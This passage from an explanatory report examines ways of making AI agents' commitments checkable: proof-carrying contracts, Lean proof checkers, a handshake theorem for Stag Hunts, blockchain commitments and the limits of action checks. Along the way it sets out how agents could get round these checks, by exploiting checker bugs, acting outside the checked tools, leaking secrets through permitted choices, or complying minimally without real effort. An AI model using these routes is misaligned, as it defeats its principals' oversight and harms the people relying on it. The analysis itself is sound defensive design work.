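| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | A bug lets the agent "prove" that the Belvedere has a rating of 7 |
| Coverage | The models include everything the tools can do | A booking site makes a second charge that the model omits |
| Control | The control step starts the contract within its clauses and keeps it there | Control waits too long and misses the deadline |
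| Execution | The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the hotel after the Airlock has checked the proof |
| Fidelity | The records stay true of the world | The records show a room that the hotel has cancelled |
| Adequacy | The clauses give the protection the parties want | The hotel is in the wrong city |
| Isolation | The agent acts only through the tools | The agent has its own copy of the family's card details |

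None of the assumptions concerns what the agent wants or how it reasons, so the family and the agency can examine the system once and use it with any agent. They can also reuse proofs about a payment or booking tool in other contracts, as long as the tools don't interfere with each other in ways the proofs assume they won't.

Even the soundness of the proof checker is an assumption. The July release notes for Lean (2026) describe a flaw that let a malicious program get Lean to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this flaw. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw in Lean, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated flaw in nanoda. Lean's developers fixed their flaw, and nanoda's had already been fixed. Running several checkers makes cheating harder, but a recipient can't be certain that a proof is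 valid just because they all accept it.

### Can agents supply the proofs?

AI systems produced very large computer-checked proofs in 2026. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and formulated its results in Lean. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI system Claude and is 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof checker Nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

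AI systems have also written long proofs about agents that make commitments. AI agents took about two months to write most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in Duclaux and colleagues' study of programs that read each other.

By comparison, proving that a booking fits the budget takes one line of arithmetic, so difficulty alone is unlikely to prevent agents from using ordinary contracts. But mathematicians can wait months for a proof, whereas a request to the Airlock expires after a fixed number of control steps. A proof about hidden records and possible cancellations may also involve many more cases than a budget check. Ciliberto and colleagues report no measurements of how often agents find the proofs in time or how much computation this takes.

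The mathematical successes also provide little evidence about whether people can write good clauses. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the statement of the hypothesis was already in Lean's mathematical library, where experts had carefully examined it. The communities then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Experts have not examined a family's travel contract in this way. If the contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, an agent can prove that every step complies even though the trip is useless.

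### A handshake for Stag Hunts

Proof-carrying contracts so far cover one agent acting under one contract. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* considers several agents that cannot read each other. They all go through a wrapper, software that takes each agent's binding declaration to cooperate or defect.

The theorem applies to games with the payoff order of a Stag Hunt, which *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes as a choice between trust and a safe gain. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. Hunting a hare gets a hunter 3 whatever the other does, and hunting the stag alone gets 0. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and may well choose the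 hare.

Ondras proves that with the wrapper, declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection and is sometimes better, and that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium where no player can be made better off without making another worse off. The result holds for any number of players and for unequal payoffs. A simple rule with this effect would make everyone cooperate if all players declare cooperation, and make everyone defect otherwise. A player who declares cooperation would then earn 4 if everyone else does too and 3 otherwise, while a player who declares defection would always earn 3.

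In the delivery deal, a company gets 5 by leaving a cooperative partner's parcels behind and only 3 by carrying them, so the deal is not a Stag Hunt. The simple rule would still favour declaring cooperation, which earns 3 or 1, over declaring defection, which always earns 1. But the rule would have to force both companies to act on their declarations, because each would want to break its promise once the other was bound. In a Stag Hunt, a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag wants to do the same anyway.

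The theorem also assumes a trusted oracle, a source of truthful reports about the agents. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* states this more exactly as the assumption that an outside attestation faithfully reflects an agent's intent. The Lean code keeps this assumption separate from the 56 definitions and results, and includes one example oracle that meets it and one that doesn't. Ondras only sketches how hardware attestation and digital identities might provide a real oracle. That leaves most of the delivery companies' problem unsolved, since A mainly doubts whether B's agent will do what it has declared.

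### Commitments on a blockchain

A blockchain can carry out an agreement about assets it controls. The companies could each lock a deposit in a smart contract, a program that the blockchain runs, and neither could withdraw its deposit except as the program allows. ETHGlobal's *Ascertainty* describes a prototype in which someone locks up a reward for proving a theorem. An AI agent submits a Lean proof, and after a short period for challenges, anyone can trigger the payout. This case is unusually favourable because a computer can check that the work is complete without any information about the outside world.

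*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes ways such commitments fail when large sums are at stake. The operator that decides the order of transactions can see an agent's commitment before it takes effect. Suppose A's agent commits to paying up to 100 for a part priced at 80. The operator can buy the part first and sell it to A for 99. A then pays 19 more than the original price, even though the blockchain carries out its commitment correctly. Agents can also feed false information into a commitment, or block messages so that a rival's commitment never arrives.

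In 2023, cryptographically proving each computation made a network of GPT-2's size run 10 to 20 times slower. Penalising breaches takes much less computation but works poorly if a single breach can be worth more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which this imbalance led to losses of $20 million.

Making a smart contract impossible to change also makes its mistakes impossible to fix. *Proof-Carrying Smart Contracts*, by Dickerson, Gazzillo and colleagues, proposes committing to a property instead of a fixed program. The owner can install a new version only with a proof that it still has the property, much as B could retrain its network under an existing deal.

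### Promises that an action check handles badly

Suppose the travel agency kept a copy of the family's card and pays a hotel directly. No call goes through the Airlock, so it can't check the payment. The records no longer match what happened unless they are updated, and the updated records may contain a violation that no model included. Adding the agency's direct payments to the models wouldn't help, because the models would then allow such a payment during any call, and the agent could never prove that a call was safe.

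The only real remedy is to close the other route. This is practical for a document, or for an account if the Airlock holds its only set of credentials, but not for parcels in a depot.

A wrong model of a tool can do as much damage. Suppose hotels may charge 10% more than the limit for extras, and whoever wrote the model doesn't know this. Bookings of 900, 500 and 500 EUR pass every check, but the family could pay 2,090 EUR. Ciliberto and colleagues say that the payment tool should record the limit plus any such allowance. If someone knows about the allowance and it is recorded this way, the third booking fails, because 990 + 550 + 550 is more than 2,000.

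The contract relies on the expert model alone for good judgement. The Belvedere's owner could write a description designed to get a high rating from that model. Recording the verdict stops the agent from asking again until it gets a favourable one, but doesn't protect against a description that works the first time. The family can test the expert on misleading examples before signing, but the promise it receives is still about the expert's ratings, and a highly rated hotel may not be pleasant.

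Effort is harder to enforce, since an agent that does nothing breaks no clause. The contract can make the agency's fee depend on the result, but results don't always reflect effort. The agent could book the first three hotels with a rating of 7 when a careful search would have found better and cheaper ones. It could also spend 900 EUR on the first night and 1,000 on the second, leaving 100 for the third. Both calls would have valid proofs. The agency might lose its 300 EUR fee, but the family could be left with 1,900 EUR of bookings for a trip it can't complete.

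A promise not to reveal what the agent has learned is weak for a different reason. If the agent's language model runs on another company's computers, that company receives everything the agent reads. The agent can also pass on information through permitted actions. Its choice among eight equally acceptable hotels can convey three bits (2³ = 8), and a long series of choices can reveal much more. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) presents a related system that checks actions against rules on effects, budgets and disclosures. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that its guarantee doesn't cover the meaning of permitted messages. The safest course is to withhold the secret from the agent, as the Airlock does with the passport.

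Network verification can test some promises that an action check cannot. Testing promises such as "I don't use the customer list you showed me" and "I treat your parcels like my own" requires comparing two runs of the same network, and an action check covers only the run that actually happens.

### One spending limit in three designs

All three designs can keep the shared account within its limit of 2,000. With a verified network, B proves that the bid is at most the money left for every input in the domain. With a program, the last line can cap the bid at the money left, and A can read that line. With an action check, the account refuses any payment that would bring the total committed above 2,000.

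For a rule this simple, the account doesn't need a proof from the agent, because it can add the two numbers itself. Proofs become useful when the safety of a payment depends on later charges, hidden records or several linked purchases. The two designs can also be combined. If B has proved that its network's bids always stay within the budget, that result supplies a proof for each payment without a new search. Checking each action still protects the account if B replaces the network, and verifying the network makes the account less likely to refuse a bid just as an auction closes.

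| | Verified network | Program | Action check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the proof shows** | Every bid in the input domain is at most the money left | Every bid the program can make is at most the money left | Every payment that the account accepts keeps the committed total within 2,000, whoever requests it |
| **What A has to trust** | The verifier, the running total, and evidence that this network makes the bids | The running total, evidence that this program makes the bids, and A's own reading or a proof checker | The checking software, the model of the payment system, and the provider's respect for payment limits |
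| **Cost** | Training a network that a verifier can handle, and a new proof after retraining | Possibly lower earnings, if a short rule bids less well than a network | Building the check and the models, keeping control of the account, and finding a proof for each payment that needs one |
| **What can still go wrong** | B uses another network, two bids draw on the same money, or a fee takes the total over the limit | B uses another program, or the running total leaves out open bids and fees | The provider charges more than the limit, someone finds another way into the account, or the agent wastes the 2,000 on useless parts |
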